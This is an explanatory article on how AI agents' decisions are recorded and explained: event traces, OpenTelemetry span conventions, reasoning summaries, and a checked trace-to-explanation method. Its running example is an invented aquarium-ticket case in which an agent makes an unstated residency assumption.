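# Short explanations and full technical traces of AI agent decisions

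## What an agent records and what it tells the user

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as web search, a code interpreter or a browser. Most current agents run on a large language model, which picks each action after reading the result of the last one. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan et al., 2026) defines such systems by their multiple steps, a state that persists between steps, and interaction with outside tools or an environment. These features make an agent's decisions harder to explain than a single chatbot reply. An explanation of why an agent recommended one hotel may need to cover twenty searches, a page that failed to load and a price limit the agent set for itself early on.

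Two kinds of text can describe an agent's run. An event trace is a step-by-step technical record of inputs, tool calls, tool results, errors, times and identifiers. The software around the model writes it while the agent works. A short explanation is a few sentences for the user about what the agent decided and why. A language model usually writes it, often the same one that did the work.

People sometimes confuse both short explanations and full traces with the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is the text a model generates for itself before it acts or answers. Written reasoning is the model's own report of how the decision came about, though it reads like a log. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) warns that this report can diverge from the actual causes of the behaviour, especially when tool results or stored memories largely determine what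 the agent does next. Some traces include the written reasoning. Users often see only a reasoning summary, a shorter version usually written by a second model.

The short explanation is for the user. Developers read the event trace, and the written reasoning if they have access to it, to find out why a run went wrong. Auditors also use the trace to check whether the agent followed a law, a contract or a company's own rules.

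### A class trip to the aquarium

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) begins with a teacher who is planning a field trip. The teacher asks an agent what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children aged seven to nine and 6 adults, and gives the ages because child tickets are probably cheaper. Before telling the agent to buy, the teacher reviews its actions and confirms that the price it found matches the website and fits the budget. When the class arrives, the aquarium asks for a surcharge because the agent had priced the tickets as if every child lived in the state.

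That is an assumption, meaning the agent made a choice that the user's request left open. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call the agent's price "task-valid" because it satisfied everything the teacher asked for, but it was not "user-valid" because it did not fit this teacher's class. A more capable agent would not necessarily have done better, since nothing in the request indicated where the children live.

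The paper gives no prices, so the ones here are invented. A resident child pays $15 and a resident adult $25, which makes $900 for the group. A non-resident child pays $22 and a non-resident adult $33, which makes $1,298. The assumption is therefore worth up to $398. This is the run as an event trace, with invented times and wording:

| Step | Seconds from start | Event | Recorded content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
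| 1 | 0.0 | Request | Total cost of aquarium tickets for 50 children aged 7 to 9 and 6 adults |
| 2 | 1.2 | Search | Query: "aquarium ticket prices". Result: eight links, with the aquarium's admissions page first |
| 3 | 2.9 | Page opened | Admissions page, loaded without error |
| 4 | 4.8 | Text read | "State residents: child $15, adult $25. Non-residents: child $22, adult $33." |
| 5 | 6.2 | Calculation | Input: 50 × 15 + 6 × 25. Output: 900 |
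| 6 | 8.0 | Answer | Total of $900, with a short explanation |

And this is the same run as a two-sentence explanation:

> The tickets will cost $900 in total. I used the prices on the aquarium's admissions page, which are $15 for a child and $25 for an adult.

Some questions about the run have answers in both versions, some in only one, and a couple in neither.

| Question | Event trace | Short explanation |
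| --- | --- | --- |
| What is the total? | Yes | Yes |
| Where did the prices come from? | Yes, down to the page and the second | Yes, by name |
| Is the arithmetic right? | Yes, from step 5 | Yes, a reader can redo it |
| Did the page list other prices? | Yes, from step 4 | No |
| Did the agent look for a group discount? | Yes: it made one general search and opened one page | No |
| Which part of the run was slow? | Yes, from the times | No |
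| Why did the agent use the resident prices? | No | No |
| Do the children live in the state? | No | No |

The trace contains far more information than the short explanation, but it lacks answers to the two questions that cost the teacher money. Step 4 contains both price lists and step 5 uses the first. No event in between records a choice, and the agent may never have compared the two lists. A reader has to infer the assumption by noticing that two of the four prices on the page are not used in the calculation. Checking that assumption then requires knowing where the children live, which only the teacher knows.

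Giving the user the whole trace therefore helps less than it seems to. The teacher in the original story reviewed the agent's actions to check that the answer matched the website, and it did. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue that even when an interface lists an agent's assumptions for the user to correct, the user still has to spot the contradiction and work out which alternatives exist. In their data analysis experiment, participants rarely proposed specific alternatives unprompted.

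A third sentence in the explanation would have helped this teacher more than the six rows of the table: "This assumes that everyone in the group lives in the state; for non-residents the total is $1,298."

### The parts of a trace

The six-row table is a simplification. Real traces have a standard structure that predates agents and comes from monitoring ordinary web services. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for the records software produces as it runs, publishes the most relevant standard.

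The basic unit of a trace is the span, which OpenTelemetry's *Traces* defines as a unit of work or operation. Each span has a name, a start time and an end time. It also carries its own identifier, the identifier of its trace, and the identifier of its parent, the larger operation it is part of. The root span has no parent and covers the whole operation. Because every other span points to a parent, software can assemble the separate records into a tree, even when they come from different machines.

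Developers can attach two kinds of detail to a span. Attributes are labelled values, such as the name of the model. Span events are timestamped notes about things that happened at one moment during the work. Each span also has a status, which is "Error" if something failed, "Ok" if a developer explicitly marked the work as successful, and "Unset" otherwise. Work that finishes without an error normally has the status "Unset".

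OpenTelemetry has added a vocabulary for generative AI on top of this. In a typical agent run, as OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes it, the root is a span named `invoke_agent`. Beneath it sits one `chat` span for each call to the language model and one `execute_tool` span for each use of a tool. In that vocabulary the aquarium run might look like this, again with invented figures:

```
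invoke_agent trip_helper       0.0–8.0 s
  chat                         0.1–1.2 s     310 tokens in,  24 out
  execute_tool web_search      1.2–2.0 s
  chat                         2.0–2.9 s     870 tokens in,  19 out
  execute_tool open_page       2.9–4.1 s
  chat                         4.1–4.8 s     905 tokens in,  15 out
  execute_tool read_text       4.8–5.0 s
  chat                         5.0–6.2 s   1,540 tokens in,  31 out
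  execute_tool calculator      6.2–6.3 s
  chat                         6.3–8.0 s   1,585 tokens in,  62 out
```

Language models process and generate text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The input count rises with each call because the model receives the conversation so far, including whatever the tools returned. The text of the admissions page accounts for the jump from 905 to 1,540. Providers generally charge by the token, so developers also use these counts to work out what a run cost.

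OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the span for every model call to record the operation, the provider and, if the operation failed, the class of error, such as a timeout. Most other attributes are recommended or conditional. They include the model's settings, the reason it stopped generating, and separate fields for the model the application requested and the model that responded. A tool span can hold the tool's name, an identifier for the call, the arguments and the result. OpenTelemetry's companion document, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, adds the agent's name, identifier and version, and an identifier that links all the messages in a conversation.

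The tree can go deeper when an agent hands part of a job to another agent. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a subagent's spans nest under the span for the main agent's tool call that started it, so a single trace covers the whole chain of delegation. Anthropic still labels this tracing a beta feature.

With these fields a developer can work out why an agent took 45 seconds to answer a simple question, because a slow tool, a slow model or a loop of retries would each leave a different pattern of spans. The aquarium mistake would leave no such pattern. The page loaded, the calculator returned the right product, and no other operation failed, so the error fields in the spans would be empty.

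### Message content is off by default

A developer could miss the aquarium mistake for a second reason. The table of six events included the text of the admissions page and the calculator's inputs, but under OpenTelemetry's conventions a trace leaves out both by default.

Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, instrumentation (the code that produces the spans) should not capture the model's instructions, the user's messages or the model's outputs by default, but should let people switch this on. Tool arguments and results are also opt-in. OpenTelemetry's reasons are that such content is often large and expensive to store, is likely to include personal data and may be subject to regulation, and that an organisation may want different people to have access to user data and to operational data. An application can record no content, which is the default; record it on the spans, which suits testing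 before release; or keep it in a separate store and put only a reference on the span, which OpenTelemetry recommends for live systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern. Instrumentation may also truncate long messages, so a trace can be missing the end of a web page even when content recording is switched on.

The default setting records step 4 of the aquarium run as one line, with the tool's name, a duration of 0.2 seconds and no error. The record includes neither the $15 nor the $22. A developer who received the teacher's complaint would know only that the agent had read something and calculated something. They could run the request again, but the aquarium might have changed its prices, and the model might act differently. So the operator has to decide before the run whether to record enough detail to explain it.

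Sentry, which sells error monitoring, has the opposite default. According to its *Data Privacy*, its integrations for agents collect prompts, responses, tool arguments and tool results unless the developer turns this off. Two companies running the same agent could therefore have very different records of the same conversation just because they bought different monitoring software.

OpenTelemetry marks its generative AI conventions as "Development", which means that names and fields may change. According to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the conventions now have their own repository. TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, also describes that repository as in development and says that content capture is still opt-in. An auditor who compares traces from different years should expect the fields to differ.

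### What developers, users and auditors need

A developer needs exact values. Suppose the agent had answered $1,050. That total would be right if a child's ticket cost $18, so an 18 replaced a 15 somewhere. If the page text in step 4 contains "$18", the page or the tool that read it is at fault. If step 4 contains "$15" and the calculator's input in step 5 contains 18, the model copied the number wrongly. These bugs need different fixes, but a sentence such as "the agent looked up the prices and added them" fits both.

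The order of the steps matters for the same reason. Suppose the agent calculates the total first and opens the page afterwards. The total is still $900 and the page still lists those prices, but the agent must have taken them from somewhere else, perhaps its training data, and was right by luck. When the aquarium raises its prices next year, that agent may well be wrong. A summary that mentions the page and the total would look the same whether the agent opened the page before or after the calculation.

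Chaduvula and colleagues offer some evidence that this level of detail is useful. They treat a run as a trajectory, in which the agent starts each step in some internal state, takes an action, observes the result and moves to a new state. In the aquarium run, opening the page is an action and the four prices are an observation. The researchers took runs from two benchmarks, one of airline customer service and one of general assistant tasks, and used a language model to check each trace against a list of rules of good conduct, without giving it the run's outcome. Losing track of the state of the task was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, and was associated with a 49% lower probability of success. For comparison, they also tried older explanation methods, which score how strongly each feature is associated with an outcome. These methods could show which kinds of behaviour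 were associated with success across many runs, but could not reliably identify the rule that an agent had broken in a particular run.

The fault may not account for all of the 49%, since a hard task could cause both the confusion and the failure.

The teacher, as the user, has to decide what to do with the agent's answer rather than repair the agent, and has roughly three options. If the whole group lives in the state, the teacher can accept the $900. If ten of the children live across the state line, the teacher can correct the agent, and the total becomes $970. If the agent has found the wrong aquarium or last year's prices, the teacher should reject the answer. To choose, the teacher needs the total, its source and the condition it depends on. The token counts and the 1.2 seconds the page took to open don't help with this decision.

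Raza and colleagues suggest that users who face an agent's recommendation repeatedly ask why they got this result, how the agent arrived at it, and what it means for them. A trace is a good record of how the agent arrived at the result, but it only partly explains why the user got it, as the aquarium run showed. What the result means for the user depends on facts about them that the trace may not contain. The $900 means the teacher will be short of money at the ticket desk if anyone in the group comes from out of state. No tool call will produce that explanation, so somebody has to write it.

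An auditor usually examines a decision long after it was made. Suppose the school district's finance office asks, four months after the trip, why it went $398 over budget. The admissions page may have changed by then, so the office needs the text as it stood on the day. It also needs to know which version of the agent ran, which model responded, and whether the teacher approved the purchase after seeing the price. Raza and colleagues summarise the auditor's need as reproducible evidence, and the developer's as traces and probes for debugging. Much of what the auditor needs is routine detail that a developer might not record, such as version numbers and conversation identifiers. The rest is message content, which default settings leave out and which an organisation may have good reason to restrict.

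Most existing tools serve developers. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) reviewed work that analyses traces and found that it aims mainly at debugging, evaluation and diagnosing failures. They knew of no earlier framework for making an agent's decision process clear to its end users. The idea that an explanation's quality depends on how well it suits its audience is much older than agents, and Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) repeat it for language models in *Explainability of Large Language Models*. Agents also produce very long records, which suit developers well but which companies can easily mistake for explanations to everybody else.

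### Sound, complete, faithful

To judge a short explanation against the run it describes, one needs a few terms that everyday English tends to blur together under "accurate".

Soundness and completeness are terms from formal logic that *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) applied to explanations of a music recommender. Soundness is the extent to which each part of an explanation is truthful about the underlying system ("nothing but the truth"). Completeness is the extent to which the explanation describes all of that system ("the whole truth"). A designer can reduce either one separately. A recommender's explanations lose soundness if they describe a simpler model than the one it uses, and completeness if they include only some of its reasoning.

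The two sentences the agent gave the teacher are sound, since the total was $900 and the page did list $15 for a child and $25 for an adult. They are incomplete because they omit the second price list and the assumption that led the agent to use the first. If the agent had added "I compared several ticket sellers", the explanation would also have been unsound, because the agent opened only one page. No short explanation can be fully complete, and this one can safely omit the search query, but it should have included the second price list and the assumption.

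A statement is grounded if it points to a particular input, source or step that supports it. For example, "A child's ticket costs $15" is grounded if it links to the admissions page or cites step 4. Grounding makes a claim easier to check, but in this case the teacher had already made that check and it did not prevent the problem.

"Faithful" has two senses, and researchers do not always say which one they mean.

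An explanation is faithful to the trace if it contains only claims that the recorded events support. "I took the prices from the aquarium's admissions page" is faithful because steps 3 to 5 contain the page, its text and the same prices in the calculation. Vineis and colleagues aim for this kind of faithfulness and say that it does not involve judging whether the agent's final answer is correct. They define a trace formally as a sequence of events $\tau = (e_1, e_2, \ldots, e_T)$, in which each event may change the information available to the agent and the last one is its response to the user. In the aquarium run, $T$ is 6, and the explanation agrees with all six events even though the price is wrong for the class.

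An explanation is faithful to the cause if it names the factors that changed the decision. Suppose the teacher asks why the agent used the resident prices, and it replies, "Because school groups usually come from nearby." That reason is sensible and may be the true one, but the agent may instead have used the resident prices because they came first on the page. In that case, it would have answered $1,298 if the aquarium had printed the other list first. The trace is the same either way, so finding out which reason is true would require swapping the lists and running the agent again.

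## How a long trace becomes a short explanation

The aquarium trace fits in a six-row table, but most traces are far longer, and a user wants an explanation of a few sentences. Vineis and colleagues collected traces of agents answering research questions. The longest trace, together with the instructions for explaining it, came to more than 250,000 tokens, about the length of two novels.

Direct prompting gives a language model the whole trace and asks for an explanation. A reasoning summary condenses what the model wrote to itself during the run. Vineis and colleagues developed a method that first builds a structured report from the events, with a pointer for every positive claim, and then writes the explanation from that report. The methods differ mainly in which errors can go unnoticed.

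### Direct prompting

Direct prompting is the quickest of these methods to build. The developer puts the trace into a prompt, adds an instruction such as "explain to the user what this agent did and why", and displays the output.

The model has to find the events that matter, work out how they relate, choose what to leave out and write readable prose in that one call, with no intermediate results to check. To check a claim such as "I compared several ticket sellers", a reader has to search the trace for a second seller. A missing assumption is even harder to spot, because the explanation contains no sentence about it to check.

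Long traces also cause a more basic failure, in which the model produces no explanation at all. Vineis and colleagues tried direct prompting on 548 traces, with up to 20 attempts at each, and got no explanation for 99 traces (18%). For one of their agents, the failure rate was 1% on one set of questions and 34.5% on another. Part of the problem was the free Gemini plan they used, because the longest traces filled its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). A larger window would presumably prevent some of these failures, but it wouldn't make the explanations easier to check.

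### Summarising the written reasoning

Many commercial models write out their reasoning before they answer and between tool calls. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google give developers summaries of this reasoning instead of the raw text, partly to prevent misuse. The settings below come from Anthropic's *Thinking*, OpenAI's equivalent guide, and Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models.

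| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | No summary on recent models | No summary | No summary |
| Setting that returns a summary | `display: "summarized"` | `summary: "auto"`, `"concise"` or `"detailed"` | `thinking_summaries: "auto"` |
| Writer of the summary | A different model from the one the developer called | A "summarizer", with no further description | Apparently the thinking model itself |
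| Text during the run | Progress updates before tool calls | Messages marked "commentary" | Partial summaries, with streaming |

By default, none of the three companies gives developers a reasoning summary. Anthropic changed its default fairly recently. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models return a summary by default, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, return an empty field unless the developer requests a summary. Anthropic says the main benefit of leaving the summary out is that the answer starts to appear sooner. Leaving it out doesn't lower the price, because all three companies charge for the full reasoning regardless of how much the developer sees.

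Anthropic describes this process in the most detail. The summarising model works with little delay, so an application can display the summary piece by piece. The model that did the reasoning never receives the summary, so it can't correct it. The developer also receives an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which they can't read but must send back unchanged with each tool result so that the reasoning model can continue from where it left off.

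Google also returns an encrypted record every time, but the summary can be empty even when the developer has turned summaries on. This happens when a request was so simple that the model barely reasoned, and sometimes when a thought contains an image. Google's older interface returns a single summary with the answer, or a rolling series of partial summaries if the developer uses streaming.

A reasoning summary covers the model's reasoning, which may not be what the user wants to know about. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a developer asks for the capital of France. The answer is six words long, but the summary is more than 70 words long and mostly discusses how brief the answer should be and whether to add a hint of Parisian charm.

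Developers have also had more trouble getting summaries from agents than from chatbots. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, developers complained that o3, which OpenAI has long since replaced, often returned no summary even when asked for one. A reply on OpenAI's behalf confirmed that this happened particularly when a request included tools, and announced a better summary system for GPT-5.

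#### Progress updates

Anthropic's recent models can also write a progress update before a tool call, telling the person watching what the agent has just found and what it will do next. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent repairing a login fault reports that the program never renews an expired token, and says it will now edit the file responsible. The developer receives a summary of the update, normally a sentence or two. If the developer sets `display` to "updates", an option still in beta, the application can show these updates while the reasoning stays hidden.

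The model writes either one update or none for each tool call. It writes fewer updates in long chains of tool calls and at higher effort settings, although users probably most want to know what is going on during a long chain. OpenAI's "commentary" messages serve a similar purpose, and developers who manage the conversation history themselves have to preserve the "commentary" label. Without it, an agent's remark that it is about to look something up can end up as its final answer.

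In the aquarium run, the updates might have been "Found the admissions page, reading the prices" and "Got the prices, calculating the total". Both are accurate and would have reassured the teacher, but the teacher still would not have known that the page had two price lists.

#### What a summary can lose

Suppose the model had written this before the calculation: "Two price lists here. School groups usually come from nearby, so I'll use the resident prices. 50 times 15 is 750, 6 times 25 is 150." One summary is "I used resident prices because school groups are usually local", which would have prompted the teacher to object. Another is "I worked out the group's total from the admission prices". Both are fair summaries. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but without information about where the class lives, a summariser has little basis for treating the remark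 about residency as a key idea.

The summary also inherits gaps and errors in the reasoning. If the model never wrote about the two lists, no summary of its reasoning can mention them. If it misread $15 as $18, an accurate summary would repeat the $18. Even a complete summary is reliable only if the reasoning is true, which is a separate problem.

### Building a checked report from the events

The method of Vineis and colleagues starts from the event trace. A language model does much of the reading, but ordinary code checks its output before a second step turns the results into prose.

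The software first normalises the trace by converting the log into a standard sequence of steps, whichever agent produced it. It labels every item the agent saw or wrote as one of six types: user query, tool input, tool output, reflection, error or final response. In the aquarium run, "50 × 15 + 6 × 25" is a tool input and "900" is a tool output. This distinction matters later because the agent wrote the formula and the calculator returned the number.

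A language model then splits the user's goal, $G$, into requirements $r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_N$, each small enough to check on its own. For the teacher's request, these might be the price of a child's ticket, the price of an adult's ticket, the price list that applies to this group, and the total. A requirement can also specify the form of the answer, such as a total in dollars.

#### What the agent treated as settled, and on what evidence

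For each step $t$, the report records a state:

$$\Sigma_t = \left(\mathcal{R}_t, \{\beta_t(r), \epsilon_t(r)\}_{r \in \mathcal{R}_t}\right)$$

$\mathcal{R}_t$ is the set of requirements that have come up so far. For each requirement $r$, $\beta_t(r)$ records whether the agent behaves as if $r$ is settled, and $\epsilon_t(r)$ records whether the trace contains evidence that settles it. Each is either "open" or "satisfied".

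The software infers the agent's commitment from its next action, $a_{t+1}$:

$$\beta_t(r) = f_\beta(a_{t+1}, r)$$

After step 4 of the aquarium run, for example, the agent multiplies 50 by 15, so it must be treating the price of a child's ticket as settled, regardless of what, if anything, it wrote about the price. The method judges the agent by its behaviour, which is sensible because a model's own report can differ from what drove its actions.

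The evidence has two parts:

$$\epsilon_t(r) = \left(\epsilon_t^{\text{int}}(r), \epsilon_t^{\text{ext}}(r)\right)$$

Internal evidence is what the agent writes in its reflections and enters into tools, while external evidence is what the tools return. The two can conflict about the same requirement.

Every "satisfied" needs a pointer. If $x$ stands for the commitment or for either kind of evidence, and $\text{supp}_x(r)$ for the set of trace items that support it, then

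$$x_t(r) = \text{satisfied} \Longrightarrow \text{supp}_x(r) \neq \varnothing$$

The report may mark something as satisfied only if it cites at least one item in the trace or, for a commitment, the goal itself. Otherwise the value stays "open".

A language model proposes the entries and their pointers. Code then discards any entry whose pointer leads to a missing item or one of the wrong type, such as a tool output cited as internal evidence. An optional further check tests whether the cited text implies that the requirement holds. Without that check, a pointer can lead to a real event that has little to do with the claim.

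#### The eight labels

The software then gives each requirement a label, $\gamma$, which depends on the three values:

$$\gamma_t(r) = f\left(\beta_t(r), \epsilon_t^{\text{int}}(r), \epsilon_t^{\text{ext}}(r)\right)$$

Each of the three values is either satisfied (1 in the table) or open (0), which gives $2^3 = 8$ combinations. The labels come from Vineis and colleagues, and the aquarium examples are invented.

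| Treated as settled | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Fully Grounded | The page lists the child price, the agent notes it down and then uses it |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Self Grounded | The agent notes that the class lives in the state, with no source, and uses resident prices |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Externally Grounded | The page lists the child price and the agent uses it without comment |
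| 0 | 0 | 0 | Genuine Gap | The agent has no prices yet and is still searching |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Ungrounded | The agent uses resident prices with nothing to show where the class lives |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Missed Internal Evidence | The agent's notes contain the price, but it searches for it again |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Missed External Evidence | The page lists the price, but the agent searches for it again |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Missed Recognition | The page and the notes both contain the price, but the agent searches again |

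In the first four rows, the agent's behaviour fits the evidence. Genuine Gap is one of them because it is sensible for an agent that has no evidence to keep looking. The last four rows are mismatches, in which the agent either acts on too little evidence ("Ungrounded") or fails to act on the evidence it has (the three "missed" labels).

In the aquarium run, the labels after step 4 depend on step 5, where the agent calculates with 15 and 25. The two ticket prices are Externally Grounded because the agent uses them and the admissions page lists them. The total is a Genuine Gap because the agent is about to calculate it. The choice of price list is Ungrounded because the agent has already settled on the resident prices, though no tool has returned anything about where the class lives and the agent has written nothing about it. The report contains this mismatch, which a person could otherwise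 find only by noticing two unused prices.

#### Where the aquarium mistake could still get through

This works only if the choice of price list is among the requirements. In their experiments, Vineis and colleagues drew up the full list of requirements from the user's request before processing the run. The teacher's request doesn't mention residency, so a model would have to think of it without having seen the admissions page. The framework also lets the software add requirements as the run goes on, and step 4, where the two price lists appear, would be the natural place to add this one. Adding requirements during the run seems much better for assumptions of this kind, but the experiments don't test it.

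An agent could also avoid the Ungrounded label by writing its assumption down. If it had noted "the class lives in the state" before the calculation, the note would count as internal evidence and the label would change to Self Grounded, which is not a mismatch. The note would have no more support than the unwritten assumption, but the developer could still find it, and could decide to show users every Self Grounded requirement as well.

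The software labels each requirement separately. After step 5, it labels the $900 total Externally Grounded because the calculator returned it. The doubt about residency stays attached to the choice of price list and does not carry over to the total, even though the total depends on that choice. Someone who reads only the entry for the total would therefore not see the doubt.

#### From report to narrative

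For each step, the finished report lists the action, the observations, the state, the labels and what changed since the previous step. A language model then writes an explanation of each step and a short overall summary. It receives the report instead of the raw trace and is instructed to refer only to what the report contains.

The overall summary for the teacher might be: "The agent found the ticket prices on the aquarium's admissions page and calculated a total of $900. It used the prices for state residents, although nothing in the run shows where the group lives." This is close to the explanation the teacher needed, but it lacks the alternative total of $1,298 because the agent never calculated it and the narrator may not add anything new.

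### How the checked report performed

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces from two sets of questions. GAIA contains tasks for general assistants, and HotpotQA contains questions that require combining facts from several places. They built two agents that could use tools such as web search, a calculator and a PDF reader. One alternates between reasoning and tool use, a common design called ReAct, and the other repeatedly plans, acts and reflects. A third group came from TRAIL, a public collection of agent traces. The same small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ran the two agents and wrote all the explanations.

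They compared direct prompting and the full method with an intermediate version. In that version, the model filled in the whole structured report in a single call, without any of the checks, and the usual narrator turned the report into prose. The full method produced an explanation for every trace.

People then evaluated a sample of 32 traces. Some attempts had failed, so the sample included 26 explanations from direct prompting and 31 from the intermediate version.

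| | Direct prompting | Report in a single call | Full method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanations that people rated | 26 | 31 | 32 |
| Positive rating for overall quality | 31% | 55% | 97% |
| Positive rating for covering the essentials | 73% | 48% | 94% |
| Fidelity of the structured report (0 to 1) | n/a | 0.061 | 0.816 |

Direct prompting covered the essentials quite well, but for 46% of its explanations, raters disagreed that the text was faithful to the trace. Many of these explanations therefore seemed reasonably complete but were wrong about what had happened, and a user who had only the explanation could not tell.

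The intermediate version, which filled in the same form without the checks, raised the share of positive overall ratings from 31% to 55%. The rest of the improvement came from the step-by-step extraction and checking. People found the intermediate version's narratives mostly true to the reports behind them, but the reports themselves were flawed.

The fidelity score in the last row compares each generated report with one that a person wrote from the trace:

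$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\sum_t m_t}{\sum_t h_t}$$

Here $h_t$ is the number of requirements in the human report at step $t$, and $m_t$ is the number of those that the generated report got right. One wrong label or pointer makes the whole entry a miss, so a score of 0.061 does not mean that 94% of the report was false. The human reports also used the researchers' own form, which the full method is designed to fill in, and this may have favored that method. Still, 74% of the single-call reports scored zero and none of the full method's did, and the scoring is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

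#### How far the results go

The sample is small, with 32 traces from only 12 questions, and Vineis and colleagues do not state how many people did the rating. Still, across four criteria and the 26 traces with both explanations, the full method was rated higher in 80 of 104 comparisons, tied in 23 and was rated lower in one.

I would not assume the 31% applies to other models, though. Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model, and a frontier model might explain a raw trace much better. Without a comparison on stronger models, it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain.

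The method also does not test whether the agent's answer is right. If the aquarium's page still listed last year's prices, those prices would count as Externally Grounded.

Finally, the report can contain only what the trace contains. Fidelity averaged 0.904 for the ReAct agent but 0.644 for the TRAIL traces, which mostly contain the agent's reasoning and do not show explicit calls to external tools. The sample included only eight TRAIL traces, so that difference is only suggestive. But OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out tool arguments and results, and under those settings the method could hardly start on the aquarium trace, because there would be no price list to cite and no formula to show what the agent had decided.

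Chaduvula and colleagues propose a "Minimal Explanation Packet" that combines each explanation with the evidence and context behind it, and with signs of how reliable it is, such as whether the agent behaves the same way when a developer replays the run. A replay could show that an agent chose the resident prices more or less at random, which a pointer to the admissions page would not.

### Finding the fault in a trace

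An explanation of a failed run isn't much use if the model that wrote it didn't notice the failure. Vineis and colleagues review several attempts to find faults automatically. For TRAIL, published in 2025, Deshpande and colleagues wrote a taxonomy of agent failures and had people use it to annotate traces. They found that the best language models then available were unreliable at identifying and diagnosing these failures. Models have improved a lot since, so the result is a poor guide to what frontier models can do now.

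Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026) found that checking only the final answer systematically misses failures caused by contaminated information, which show up only in the trace. Some newer tools give a language model a narrower job than finding whatever went wrong. AgentPex, for example, has the model check whether a run met particular safety and formatting requirements, which is probably easier.

The rule checks by Chaduvula and colleagues are of this narrower kind. GPT-5 checked the runs, 50 of which came from the airline benchmark, against six rules. It flagged the clearest sign of failure, losing track of the state of the task, in 53% of failed airline runs and 19% of successful ones. The agent succeeded in 37.5% of the runs with this fault and 73.5% of those without it. The 49% mentioned earlier is therefore a relative reduction in the success rate, equivalent to a drop of 36 percentage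 points.

Most of the other rules were much less informative. GPT-5 marked poor error recovery in 68% of both failed and successful runs. It marked incorrect tool use more often in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%). Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that agents marked this way may have been attempting more complex tool use. The percentages imply 31 successes and 19 failures, but the paper's overview of the same runs lists 28 and 22, so the exact rates are uncertain.

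They also checked 33 runs on web-based tasks. The agent chose the wrong tool only in runs that failed, and they treat this as a decisive fault. But only two runs succeeded, so the error could easily be absent from both by chance.

These numbers show which marks go together with failure, but not how often GPT-5's marks were correct, because Chaduvula and colleagues leave human evaluation for later work.

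Vineis and colleagues had a model called Muse Spark rate explanations that people had also rated, and it was far too lenient on overall quality. It gave negative ratings to 11 of the 33 explanations that people had rated negatively. Among the 23 direct-prompting explanations that both had rated, the model approved 83%, compared with 22% for people.

It did better on faithfulness. For this, it compared each explanation with the full method's structured report, whereas the human raters used the trace. It caught 14 of the 16 explanations that people judged unfaithful, but the figures imply that it also rejected about 20 that people had accepted. A developer could use such a check to decide which explanations a person should review, but more than half of those it flagged would be fine.

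## Explaining why the agent chose this goal or plan

A checked report can show that the aquarium agent had no evidence for choosing the resident prices. The teacher also needs to know that there was an alternative and what it would have cost.

Users set an agent's overall goal, but a request rarely specifies everything, so the agent makes further choices about what to pursue. It has to choose one reading of an unclear request, such as whether "how much do tickets cost" means the price today or on the day of the trip. It splits the goal into subgoals, such as finding a price list and then working out the total. If aims conflict, it has to rank them, such as by putting a low price ahead of a refundable ticket. It also decides when a result is good enough to stop. The aquarium agent stopped after one page, without looking for a group discount.

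In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what people leave out of their requests. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, which searches for sources and writes a long report with citations. They then compared the first wording of each question with the last. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last wording contained information the first lacked. In 45% of those 176 pairs, the first wording lacked scope (such as a place, period or population), which the teacher also left out. It lacked precise terminology in 37% and preferences about the answer in 33%.

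### Valid for the request, valid for the user

The $900 total was valid for the teacher's request as worded, but not for the teacher's class. Wen and colleagues measured a similar gap on a larger scale. They removed details from benchmark questions, gave both versions to three agents, and had a language model grade every answer against the full question. Scores fell substantially for most agents and benchmarks when the scope or the technical terms were missing. But for the two agents whose citations they could check, the share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly.

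Some of that drop was inevitable, because the grader applied requirements that the agent had never seen. The search records are more informative. Without the details, the agents' search queries contained fewer words from the user's question and usually more words that had appeared nowhere in the run. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents were replacing the missing details with what they had learned in training. If so, the trace often contains no source for an assumption, and the explanation has to present it as an assumption.

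### Aims, beliefs and contrasts

Research on explaining an agent's goals is older than language model agents. Much of it concerns belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, programs that store their beliefs and goals explicitly and use them to choose actions. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), a review of the field, describes a design by Maaike Harbers and colleagues that logs the agent's past beliefs, goals and actions. When someone asks about an action, an algorithm selects the relevant beliefs and goals from the log. The review gives the example of a boy who opens a window. A belief-based explanation is that he believed someone was outside, and a goal-based explanation is that he wanted to see who it was.

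*User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, a set of slides by Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, notes that the explanation comes straight from the agent's own reasoning, so nobody has to build anything extra, but it may not be a good explanation for people. Language model agents lack this advantage because they normally have no explicit store of beliefs and goals to search. The model has to reconstruct its reasons, and it may get them wrong.

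In the aquarium case, a goal-based explanation would be "I used these prices to work out your total", which the teacher already knew. A belief-based explanation would be "I used these prices because I assumed everyone was a state resident", which would expose the mistake.

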